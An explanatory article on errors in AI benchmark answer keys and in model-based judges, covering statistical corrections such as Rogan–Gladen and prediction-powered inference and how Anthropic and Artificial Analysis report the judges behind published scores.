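Errors occur even in easy benchmarks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reviewed GSM8K and the high school mathematics questions in MMLU, and found invalid questions that an earlier clean-up had missed. One recurring mistake was treating percentage growth or depreciation as linear. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Reference answers generated by a program can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the program behind a set of tax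 questions left out a rule that stops an amount from falling below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

Difficult benchmarks are more exposed to wrong reference answers, partly because of how their creators select questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) instructed reviewers to discard exact-match questions that a model had answered correctly, and didn't require them to verify an answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong reference answer is more likely to survive this process, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong references, and models fail all of those and 20% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 submissions, 50 bad questions and 190 sound ones survive, so the share with wrong references rises from 5% to 21%.

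In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Experts and models found 668 sound as published. The team revised another 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 36.8% had an invalid reference answer.

With the revised benchmark, the scores of seven models rose by roughly 8 to 11 points, but their order stayed the same. The old benchmark therefore seems to have been much worse at measuring models' accuracy than at ranking them. The size of the gain is less certain, because models helped to find errors and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the models' help may still have pulled some revised answers towards the answers models tend to give.

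Researchers have checked physics questions especially closely. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with incorrect or unphysical reference answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) was a larger audit, covering six benchmarks. For four of them, physicists examined the questions on which the scorer had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows what they judged to be at fault.

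| Benchmark | Question or reference answer | Scorer | Tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |

Most scoring errors in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics come from their rule-based scorers. Humanity's Last Exam uses a model judge, which was at fault in 4 of 98 cases. The questions and reference answers caused most of the failures there, so a better judge would have recovered very few marks.

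This audit checked only rejected answers, which can inflate the corrected scores. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues excluded 86 of the 202 questions. Removing 86 questions that the model always failed could by itself raise the score to 82%. Removing a question is fair when its reference answer is wrong. But some questions were removed for being ambiguous, and an ambiguous question stayed in if the model happened to guess the intended meaning. The corrected score is therefore probably somewhat too high. This objection applies less to the result for CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics. The experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same judge.

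Checking questions where models disagree with the reference answer is an efficient way to find errors in the key, as long as a person decides which is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed questions that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key, and found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question statistics exam. But the models are often wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, a verifier checked 998 questions on which at least half of the models had chosen the same answer against the key. The key was wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. The audit rightly doesn't apply the 24% error rate to the benchmarks as a whole, because it selected these questions based on the models' disagreement with the key.

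Question writers can prevent some errors by writing out a full solution. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required contributors to do this, even though neither the tested models nor the judges would see the solutions. In several cases, writing the solution revealed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. Contributors also reviewed their own questions that no model had solved.

Even experts' full solutions can be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations collected from theoretical physicists. They decided against a model judge because it could introduce its own errors, and instead specified values for the physical quantities so that a program could check each answer as a number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems. When the team consulted the physicists who had written them, all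 but one of these apparent failures turned out to come from subtle errors in the human solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each correction raised Astra's score by two percentage points, and the two best agents finished six points apart.

The team found these errors because Astra disagreed with the reference answers. If an agent had matched a wrong answer, nobody would have had reason to recheck it. A chance match is unlikely because the answers are hard-to-guess numbers. But some of the physicists had used AI tools when solving their own problems, so a person and an agent could have made the same mistake.

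## How judge errors change a reported score, and how to correct it

After people check a sample of a judge's verdicts, the evaluator can estimate how often the judge rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. These two rates determine how far the reported score is from the true one, so the evaluator can use them to correct the reported score. The arithmetic below assumes the human labels are correct.

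### How errors move a score

A judge accepts some responses that are correct and some that are wrong, and the reported score counts both groups:

reported = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers (90.25% of all responses) and 10% of the wrong ones (0.5%), so the reported score is 90.8%. A model with a true accuracy of 10% gets 18.5%, and almost half of that comes from wrong answers the judge accepted. At a true accuracy of about 67%, the two kinds of error cancel and the reported score equals the true accuracy.

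Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates scores below some threshold and understates scores above it. The threshold depends on the balance between false acceptances and false rejections.

The true scores of the two models in this example are 85 points apart, but their reported scores are only about 72 points apart. A judge with the same error rates for every model shrinks every gap by the same factor, called Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.85 here. As long as J is above zero, only chance can change the ranking.

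### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for the true score gives

true = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was designed for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed for a worked example. Its benchmark includes real questions about South Korean fire-safety rules, with official answers from the National Fire Agency as references. GPT-4o judged its own answers, and two of the researchers rated them independently. The calculation would be the same for a mathematics benchmark.

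| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

GPT-4o scored 72.0% when graded by people and 62.1% when graded by the judge. The judge's sensitivity is 61.2/72.0 = 0.85, and its specificity is 27.1/28.0 = 0.968. Putting these into the correction gives (0.621 − 0.032)/0.818 = 0.72, which has to match the human score because both rates were calculated from the same answers.

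The correction is more useful for responses that nobody has labelled. If the same judge, with the same error rates, gives another system a score of 80%, that system's true score would be (0.80 − 0.032)/0.818, or 93.9%.

This step assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. It must be equally good at recognising their correct answers and equally good at catching their wrong ones, even if one system is right more often. That may not hold here. Chae and colleagues found that most false rejections occurred when the official answer was short and the model's answer was more detailed, so a system that writes shorter answers might avoid many of them. If the judge's sensitivity for that system were 0.95, a reported 80% would correspond to a true score of 83.7%, about ten points lower than the first estimate.

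An impossible corrected score can be a sign that the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't carry over to the new system. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.968, a reported score of 90% would correct to 106%. Sampling error can cause a small excess over 100%, but a large one suggests that the judge's error rates are different for the new system. The Python code that Lee, Zeng and colleagues provide caps such values at 100%, so it helps to check the uncapped figure first.

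Error rates can also vary between kinds of answer. If a judge handles whole numbers better than algebraic expressions, its overall sensitivity will depend on how many of each the benchmark contains. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of responses. An evaluator can do a simple version of this by correcting each group's score with that group's error rates, then averaging the corrected scores in proportion to group size. Each group needs its own labels.

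### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge never accepts a wrong answer but accepts a slightly higher share of model A's correct answers than of model B's, perhaps because B uses less familiar notation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Reported score | 88.2% | 87.4% |
| Corrected with A's sensitivity | 90.0% | 89.2% |
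| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 90.0% | 92.0% |

B is two points better than A but appears worse. The order flips when the judge's sensitivity for B falls below 95.9%. Correcting both scores with A's sensitivity leaves the order wrong, and the corrected scores may look more trustworthy than the raw ones.

An evaluator needs nearly 600 labelled correct responses from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a sensitivity of 0.98 from one of 0.95. A check of 100 responses per model would usually miss the difference.

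A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge agreeing with people on a fraction r of a model's responses can misstate that model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. If the judge agrees with people on 98% of each model's responses, the evaluator can be certain of the order only when the true scores are more than four percentage points apart. That margin covers the worst case, in which all the errors for one model are false acceptances and all those for the other are false rejections.

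Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. This happens, for example, when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key for a set of two-option questions, and every tested model gets right all the questions the judge gets right, plus some others. All the models then match the judge on the questions it answers correctly. On the rest, a model matches the judge only when it is wrong, so better models score lower. A judge that follows a correct reference answer avoids this problem.

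*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal in real data, from a comparison of Google's Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
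| Rogan–Gladen, same rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

On the biology questions, Gemma was ahead of Qwen, but the raw scores put it well behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates more than doubled the error. Fiedler shows that the corrected comparison multiplies any mismatch between the models' error rates by 1/J, where J is 0 if the verdicts carry no information. J was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

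These judges were much worse than those in the validation studies of answer matching, and they probably had no reference answers. With a J of 0.95, the same mismatch would grow by only about 5%. The mathematics result is more relevant to ordinary benchmarks because the two models' difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. Even so, the shared correction gave Gemma a clear but false deficit. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, the difference in J, and the confidence interval for that difference, and treats a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing rates between models.

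### Confidence intervals that include the judge's errors

An ordinary confidence interval for a benchmark score reflects only the number of questions. A corrected score also depends on estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which are uncertain too. Let p be the reported score from n responses, θ the corrected score, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. If people labelled m₁ correct responses and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

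[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ ] / (s + c − 1)²

The first term comes from the benchmark questions, the second from the estimate of sensitivity and the third from the estimate of specificity. Dividing by J² makes all three larger. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

Suppose the judge's error rates in the legal example came from 200 labelled answers, 144 correct and 56 wrong, and the judge gave the second system 80% on 1,000 responses. The uncorrected confidence interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. After correction, with the small-sample adjustments that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend, it runs from 87% to 100%. About five sixths of the variance comes from the 200 labelled answers, so having the judge mark a million more responses would hardly narrow the interval. The corrected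 interval also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both systems.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. Each simulation had 1,000 test responses and 200 labelled ones. The corrected 95% interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true score where the judge's errors cancelled out.

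Evaluators can narrow the interval by choosing which responses to label. For a strong model, most of the uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, so correct responses are more informative. In the legal example, about 180 of the 200 labels would go to correct responses under the formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive. But nobody knows which responses are correct until people label them. Evaluators who use the judge's verdicts as a guide have to weight the sample to account for how it was chosen.

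If people are labeling some responses anyway, the evaluator could simply report the human score on that sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone. The next table applies their formula to judges with equal sensitivity and specificity, assuming unlimited judge verdicts.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True accuracy at which the correction is more precise |
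|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 98% | 2% to 98% |

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and the evaluator uses this correction with labels on that same model's responses. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity is therefore worse than no judge. The comparison changes when the evaluator can reuse old labels, because the correction then needs no new human work.

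A correction based on few labels can also make a ranking worse. Lee, Zeng and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their replies, using 100 random splits of the data. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores gave the correct order in 86% of splits. Correcting them with labels for 10% of the data lowered that to 46%, while labels for 40% raised the figure from 61% to 75%. Gemini 3 Flash's raw scores never gave the correct order, but correcting them with the 10% sample gave it in 37% of splits. An evaluator who only wants a ranking may do better to use a good judge's raw scores than to correct them from a small sample.

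### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts, and it doesn't require the evaluator to calculate sensitivity or specificity. In the basic version, the estimate is the judge's average score on the unlabelled responses plus the average human score minus the average judge score on the labelled ones.

Suppose people label 200 of a model's responses and accept 144, or 72%. The judge accepts 124 of the same 200, or 62%, so it is 10 points too strict on this sample. On another 10,000 responses from the same model, the judge accepts 64%. Adding the 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 74% for those responses.

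This moves the human score of 72% up by two points because the judge's verdicts suggest that the labelled responses were slightly worse than the rest. A refined version called PPI++ makes only part of that adjustment:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the rest − judge's score on the sample)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimize the variance. If the verdicts are uninformative, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human score. If the judge is perfect and the unlabelled set is very large, λ is close to 1. With error rates like those in the legal study, λ is about 0.7 and the estimate is 73.4%.

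The next table compares the methods' precision, using the legal study's rates, 200 human labels and 10,000 other verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, basic | ±4.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 points |

Reaching ±4.1 points with human labels alone would take about 460 labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which prediction-powered methods have lower variance than Rogan–Gladen. The difference here arises mainly because Rogan–Gladen uses the labelled responses only to estimate the judge's error rates, although they are also direct evidence of the model's accuracy.

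Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of the responses being scored. Even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for two systems, adding a ten-point difference measured on one to the other's score of 80% would give 90%. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct figure, 94%, because it allows the systems' accuracies to differ. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which earlier results influence which models people compare next.

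Separate labels for each tested model seem safer when leaderboard scores are close, and PPI++ makes better use of them. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9 that included its true lead of 0.3. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Because the judge is so poor, the estimate depends mostly on the human-labelled questions, and Gemma may have done unusually well on those in the biology sample.

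### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, this kind of saving can at most halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many verdicts the judge provides. An evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge.

The proof first shows that, under any unbiased method, judge verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true marks. The optimally weighted form of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when there are far more verdicts than labels. The proof then shows that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the multiplier can't exceed 2.

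The theorem applies when verdicts and true marks are both yes or no, people label a random sample, and the method is unbiased and uses no information about the individual questions. "No more accurate" compares the judge's rate of correct verdicts with the tested model's rate of correct answers. Because these rates measure different tasks, the comparison makes most sense when judging a response is about as hard as answering the question.

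In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, where Dorner and colleagues graded one model's answers against another's, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below 2 when GPT-4 judged chat replies on MT-Bench.

Dorner and colleagues accept that benchmarks with reference answers are an exception, because checking an answer against a reference is much easier than finding the answer. The next table applies their formula to a judge that accepts 98% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones.

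| Tested model's true accuracy | Judge's agreement with the truth | Most that verdicts can multiply the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 4.5 |
| 80% | 96.4% | 4.7 |
| 95% | 97.6% | 2.6 |
| 98% | 97.8% | 1.7 |

This judge is much more accurate than a model that scores 50% or 80%, so using its verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed by more than three quarters. When the tested model scores 98%, it is right slightly more often than the judge, and the theorem applies again. The reply is therefore strong for hard benchmarks but weak for nearly solved ones.

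Dorner and colleagues consider two other ways around the limit. The first is to let the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no, which consistently helped in their MMLU tests. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the multiplier rose slightly above 2 for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. The second is to divide the questions into groups and sample from each, which rarely raised the multiplier above 2 for leading models.

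An evaluator can also use the judge only where it is likely to be right. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a classifier to predict when a judge will agree with people, and keeps the judge's labels for those cases. It tested this on about 55,000 comparisons of chat replies, where GPT-5.2 agreed with people only 68% of the time. Filtering probably helps less when a judge already agrees with people on 98% of short answers.

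None of these methods helps when the grading standard is unclear. *NL-PAC* (2026) distinguishes judge error, which Dorner and colleagues study, from ambiguity in the instructions. If a benchmark doesn't specify whether 2.83 is acceptable for √8, the evaluator has to decide that before a corrected score is meaningful.

### When the same judge gives different verdicts

Judges can change their verdicts between runs, mostly on borderline responses. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) measured this for a judge choosing the better of two replies. On 43% of pairs, the judge's probability of choosing the first reply was between 20% and 80%, so a second run could easily have produced the opposite verdict. Storing only one verdict per pair hides this uncertainty. Matching a short answer to a reference should produce far fewer borderline cases.

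Inconsistent judging usually has a small effect on an average score. If the judge is equally likely to mark 40 of 1,000 responses right or wrong and is consistent on the rest, the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. With 430 such responses, the standard deviation would be about 1 point. The usual confidence interval already includes this variation if the judge marks each response once and the questions are a random sample. The variation matters more when someone reruns the judge on the same responses and interprets a half-point change as an improvement.

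Averaging several runs makes the score more stable but doesn't remove bias. A majority vote can change the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so the validation study has to use the same number of votes as the benchmark.

### When the judge changes or disappears

Many evaluators use a judge that runs on its developer's servers, so they have to use a different judge if the developer updates or retires the model. Yang, Hou and Yang point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) that a new judge can change a score even when the responses stay the same. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that scores for single answers would probably fluctuate more than pairwise comparisons if the judge changed.

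Changing the judge can shift a score by several points. In the legal example, a judge with the same specificity but a sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 0.85 would raise GPT-4o's score from 62.1% to 69.3% for the same answers.

An evaluator can detect such a change by keeping a fixed set of responses and running both the old and new judges on it. Suppose that, out of 500 stored responses, the new judge accepts 20 that the old one rejected and rejects 5 that the old one accepted. The new judge's score is then 3 points higher, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Running the old judge twice shows how many such changes come from ordinary variation between runs. This check needs no human labels, but establishing which judge is more accurate does.

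Fiedler notes that existing human labels remain usable after a change of judge, because they describe the responses, not the judge. The evaluator runs the new judge on the labelled responses, measures its error rates and uses them to redo the correction. To keep a leaderboard comparable, the evaluator should also rescore the older models' stored responses with the new judge. If nobody kept those responses, the evaluator must correct the old and new scores for their respective judges' errors before ranking them together.

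An evaluator who wants a direct comparison has to run the check before the old judge becomes unavailable. An open-weight judge such as gpt-oss-120b avoids much of this problem because the evaluator can keep a copy, though software changes may still alter a few verdicts.

A judge's error rates can change even when the judge stays the same, because the models being tested change. Outputs labelled in 2024 may include few of the long responses and little of the unusual notation that newer models produce. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of how long a trained judge remains useful. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a correction for cases where the labelled outputs or the human raters differ from those the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about.

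## What published results disclose about their judges

Readers can correct a score for its judge's errors, or notice that the judge has changed, only if the publisher identifies the judge. A developer can name the judge in a system card, the long report it publishes with a new model. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and another *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of both in September. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse.

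Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, publishes the same kind of detail in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which explains how it calculates its Intelligence Index from nine benchmarks. One developer and one evaluator are too few to show what the whole industry does, but their choices are easy to compare because they use several of the same benchmarks.

### Which judges graded which benchmarks

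Most of the benchmarks below have short reference answers. DRACO, which tests long research reports, and GDP.pdf, which tests answers about professional documents, use rubrics instead. A rubric lists the criteria that a response has to meet. CritPt consists of physics research problems, and HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Document | Benchmark | Judge | Judge's prompt | Benchmark's own scorer | Human check |
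|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June and September cards | Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | not mentioned | none reported |
| June and September cards | DRACO | Claude Opus 4.6 | DRACO's own | replaced (Gemini 3 Pro) | none reported |
| June card | CharXiv | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | CharXiv's own | replaced (GPT-4o) | none reported |
| June card | ChartMuseum | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChartMuseum's own | replaced (GPT-4.1-mini) | none reported |
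| June card | *ChartQAPro* | rules only | – | kept | – |
| June card | USA Mathematical Olympiad | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview | not given | MathArena's method | none reported |
| September card | CritPT-Corrected | Claude Opus 4.8 | not given | replaced (automated pipeline) | none reported |
| September card | GDP.pdf | Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | replaced (Gemini 3 Flash) | none reported |
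| September card | Chartography | not named | not given | experts' ranges kept | none reported |
| Intelligence Index | HLE-Diamond | GPT-5.6 Luna | official | not mentioned | mentioned, no figures |
| Intelligence Index | GDP.pdf | GPT-5.6 Luna | inputs described | replaced (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | no figures |
| Intelligence Index | CritPt v2 | official grading server | – | kept | – |

None of the results in the table has a published rate of agreement between the judge and human graders. Anthropic specifies the tested model's reasoning effort for most results but rarely specifies the judge's. Artificial Analysis includes the judge's reasoning effort with its name, as in "GPT-5.6 Luna (medium)".

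Anthropic reports that it grades Chartography using the official tasks and acceptable ranges, but it doesn't name the grading model. The omission probably matters little here, because the ranges determine most verdicts.

It could matter more for ArXivMath, a set of questions drawn from recent research papers. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics problems, maintains the benchmark and a leaderboard. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 itself and took the competing scores from the leaderboard. Without tools, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73%, or 179 and 170 correct responses out of 196 (49 problems with four attempts at each).

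Anthropic doesn't state which scorer it used for its own run. If the two runs used different scorers, MathArena's could produce the nine-response gap by rejecting just 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers. Huang and colleagues measured error rates of that size for rule-based scorers. If both runs used the same scorer, such rejections are much less likely to explain the gap.

*ChartQAPro* is the only chart benchmark in the June card with rule-based scoring. Giving Mythos 5 programming tools raised its score by 7.3 points on ChartMuseum and 4.6 on CharXiv, but by only 1.3 on *ChartQAPro*, to 72.9%. Flawed rules or reference answers may be causing correct responses to be marked wrong, which tools can't fix, or the questions may be of a kind where tools help less. Reading a sample of the rejected answers could show which explanation is right.

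### Claude models grading Claude models

Anthropic used a Claude model, alone or on a panel, for each of its results where the table names a model judge. This could introduce self-preference, but giving the judge a reference answer limits how much that can affect its scoring.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam give an idea of how much of a gap between models judge error can explain. In June Anthropic reported 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools, with Opus 4.6 as the judge, and listed a published score of 44.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two models were equally accurate and false acceptances explained the whole gap, Opus 4.6 would have accepted 26% of Mythos 5's wrong answers, which seems far too many for a capable judge that can see the reference answer. Mythos 5's lead is therefore probably real, though its exact size depends partly on the judges.

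Rubrics leave more to the judge's discretion. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has more than 48,000 rubric items. The June card lists 62.7% for Mythos 5, graded by Opus 4.8, and 56.5% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had published using its own grader. Anthropic notes the difference in graders under its chart. Changing the judge can shift DRACO scores by more than this 6.2-point gap, so the gap is weak evidence that Mythos 5 is better.

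Anthropic also used Opus 4.8 to choose the better of two pieces of work on an internal benchmark of 294 finance tasks. Opus 4.8 preferred the Fable 5 model's work to its own in 74% of comparisons, so it wasn't simply choosing its own work. But all the models in the reported comparisons were Claude models, so the result can't show whether Opus 4.8 favours them over competitors. Anthropic describes the grader's preferences as "in line with the expected capability ordering" and treats this as a consistency check. This offers some reassurance about the ranking but doesn't replace human grades.

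### Panels of judges

Using several judges can reduce the influence of any one. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic followed MathArena's method for grading proofs. A neutral model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first rewrote each proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models then graded the rewritten proof against a rubric, and the proof received the lowest of the three scores.

The lowest-score rule is a good defence against a lenient judge, because a Claude model that overrates a Claude proof can't raise the result above Gemini's score. But the rule also causes more false rejections. If each judge wrongly deducted marks from 2% of perfect proofs, and their mistakes were independent, nearly 6% of perfect proofs would lose marks. Rewriting probably hides the author's style, but it could also fix a gap in the proof or introduce one.

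These risks had little effect on the published result. Mythos 5 scored 99.8% at its three higher effort settings. Only one of the 240 attempts across all settings lost marks from more than one judge, and Mythos 5 had not presented that proof as a full solution. All three judges could still have missed the same gap in a proof.

AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's benchmark of office work, has a panel of judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only one of them judges each rubric check, and it is the same one every time. If one judge scored models from its own family three points too high and handled a third of the checks, those models would gain about one point overall. Using one judge per check costs a third as much as using all three, but it can't show where the judges would disagree.

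Artificial Analysis uses one OpenAI model to grade HLE-Diamond answers, including those from OpenAI's own models. An evaluator independent of every developer can therefore still use a judge related to some of the models it tests.

### Why evaluators replace an official judge

Anthropic had to replace the judge used in the DRACO paper, Gemini 3 Pro, because that model is no longer available. It substituted Opus 4.6 and kept the published prompt, the scoring formula and the practice of averaging five grading runs. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the paper's because, according to the paper, the choice of judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points while preserving the order of the systems. That finding about order covers the systems in the paper and may not hold for two models a point apart.

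In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) made GPT-5.6 Luna the judge for three benchmarks. Luna replaced GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, a Qwen3 model on a test of long-document reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The company chose Luna for its "strong agreement with human judgment" in validation, but the announcement doesn't give the sample size or the rate of agreement.

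After the update that introduced the new judge, most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. Scores on a single benchmark may have moved more, because the index averages several. If a benchmark makes up 10% of an index, a five-point change in its score moves the index by half a point. The update also changed the tasks and grading of a customer-service benchmark, so the new judge wasn't the only cause of the changes.

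Artificial Analysis attributes the slight overall increase in scores to more robust grading. Better grading would raise scores if GPT-4o and the other old judges had rejected correct answers that Luna accepts, which is plausible for models of that age. But scores would also rise if Luna accepted more wrong answers. Readers would need the human labels, which are unpublished, to tell which explanation is right.

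Cost may be a third reason, though neither publisher gives it for these benchmarks. It is a weak reason when answers are short. *xVerify* reports a cost of half a cent per verdict for GPT-4o with reasoning, and at that rate grading all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would cost $12.50. Rubrics cost more because they require more verdicts. Artificial Analysis has each model attempt every GDP.pdf task five times and judges each of the 1,275 criteria in a separate call, which comes to 6,375 calls per model.

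Anthropic gives no reason for replacing the judges on CharXiv, ChartMuseum and GDP.pdf, though it kept the original prompts for CharXiv and ChartMuseum. A newer model probably grades chart answers better than GPT-4o, but readers will compare the new scores with earlier ones from the official judge. The best models now score about 93% on CharXiv, so even a one-point difference between the judges would matter there. Anthropic could easily measure the difference by scoring one set of responses with both judges.

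Replacing a judge is easier to defend when the evaluator then keeps the replacement. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to judge Humanity's Last Exam in both its June and September cards, although it had stronger models by September. Keeping the same judge makes its own scores more comparable over time. When models could search the web, Anthropic also used a Claude model to look for runs that had found the benchmark's answers online, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. It switched this detector from Opus 4.6 in June to Opus 5 in September, so better detection could have lowered the later scores slightly.

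### Changing the questions and the scorer together

Scores are hard to interpret when several things change at once, as with CritPt. Its answers are formulas, numbers or Python functions, in formats that a program can check. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 28.6%, a result Artificial Analysis had obtained through the benchmark's official grading system.

By September, Anthropic had made its own version of CritPT, called CritPT-Corrected. Experts rewrote 31 of the 71 problem statements because they were ambiguous, lacked necessary information or contained typos. The tested models had tools, and Opus 4.8 compared their responses with the reference solutions.

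Correcting the statements was sensible, since a model shouldn't lose marks for misreading an ambiguous question. The reason for replacing the official scorer is less clear, and Anthropic doesn't give one. A program can test a Python function by running it, but a judge that only reads the code may miss a small mistake. Anthropic doesn't say whether Opus 4.8 could run code.

The corrected version is also internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Anthropic could still separate the effect of changing the grader from the effect of correcting the problems by having the official system and Opus 4.8 grade the same answers to the 40 unchanged problems. Any difference between the two scores would come from the graders.

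### A ten-point change on GDP.pdf

Three organisations have published GDP.pdf scores, and each ran the test differently. Surge AI, which created the benchmark, gives the model the original PDF and reports a strict pass rate, the share of responses that meet every criterion. Anthropic reports the average share of criteria met. Artificial Analysis gives the model the extracted text, with page images if the model accepts them, and reports both measures.

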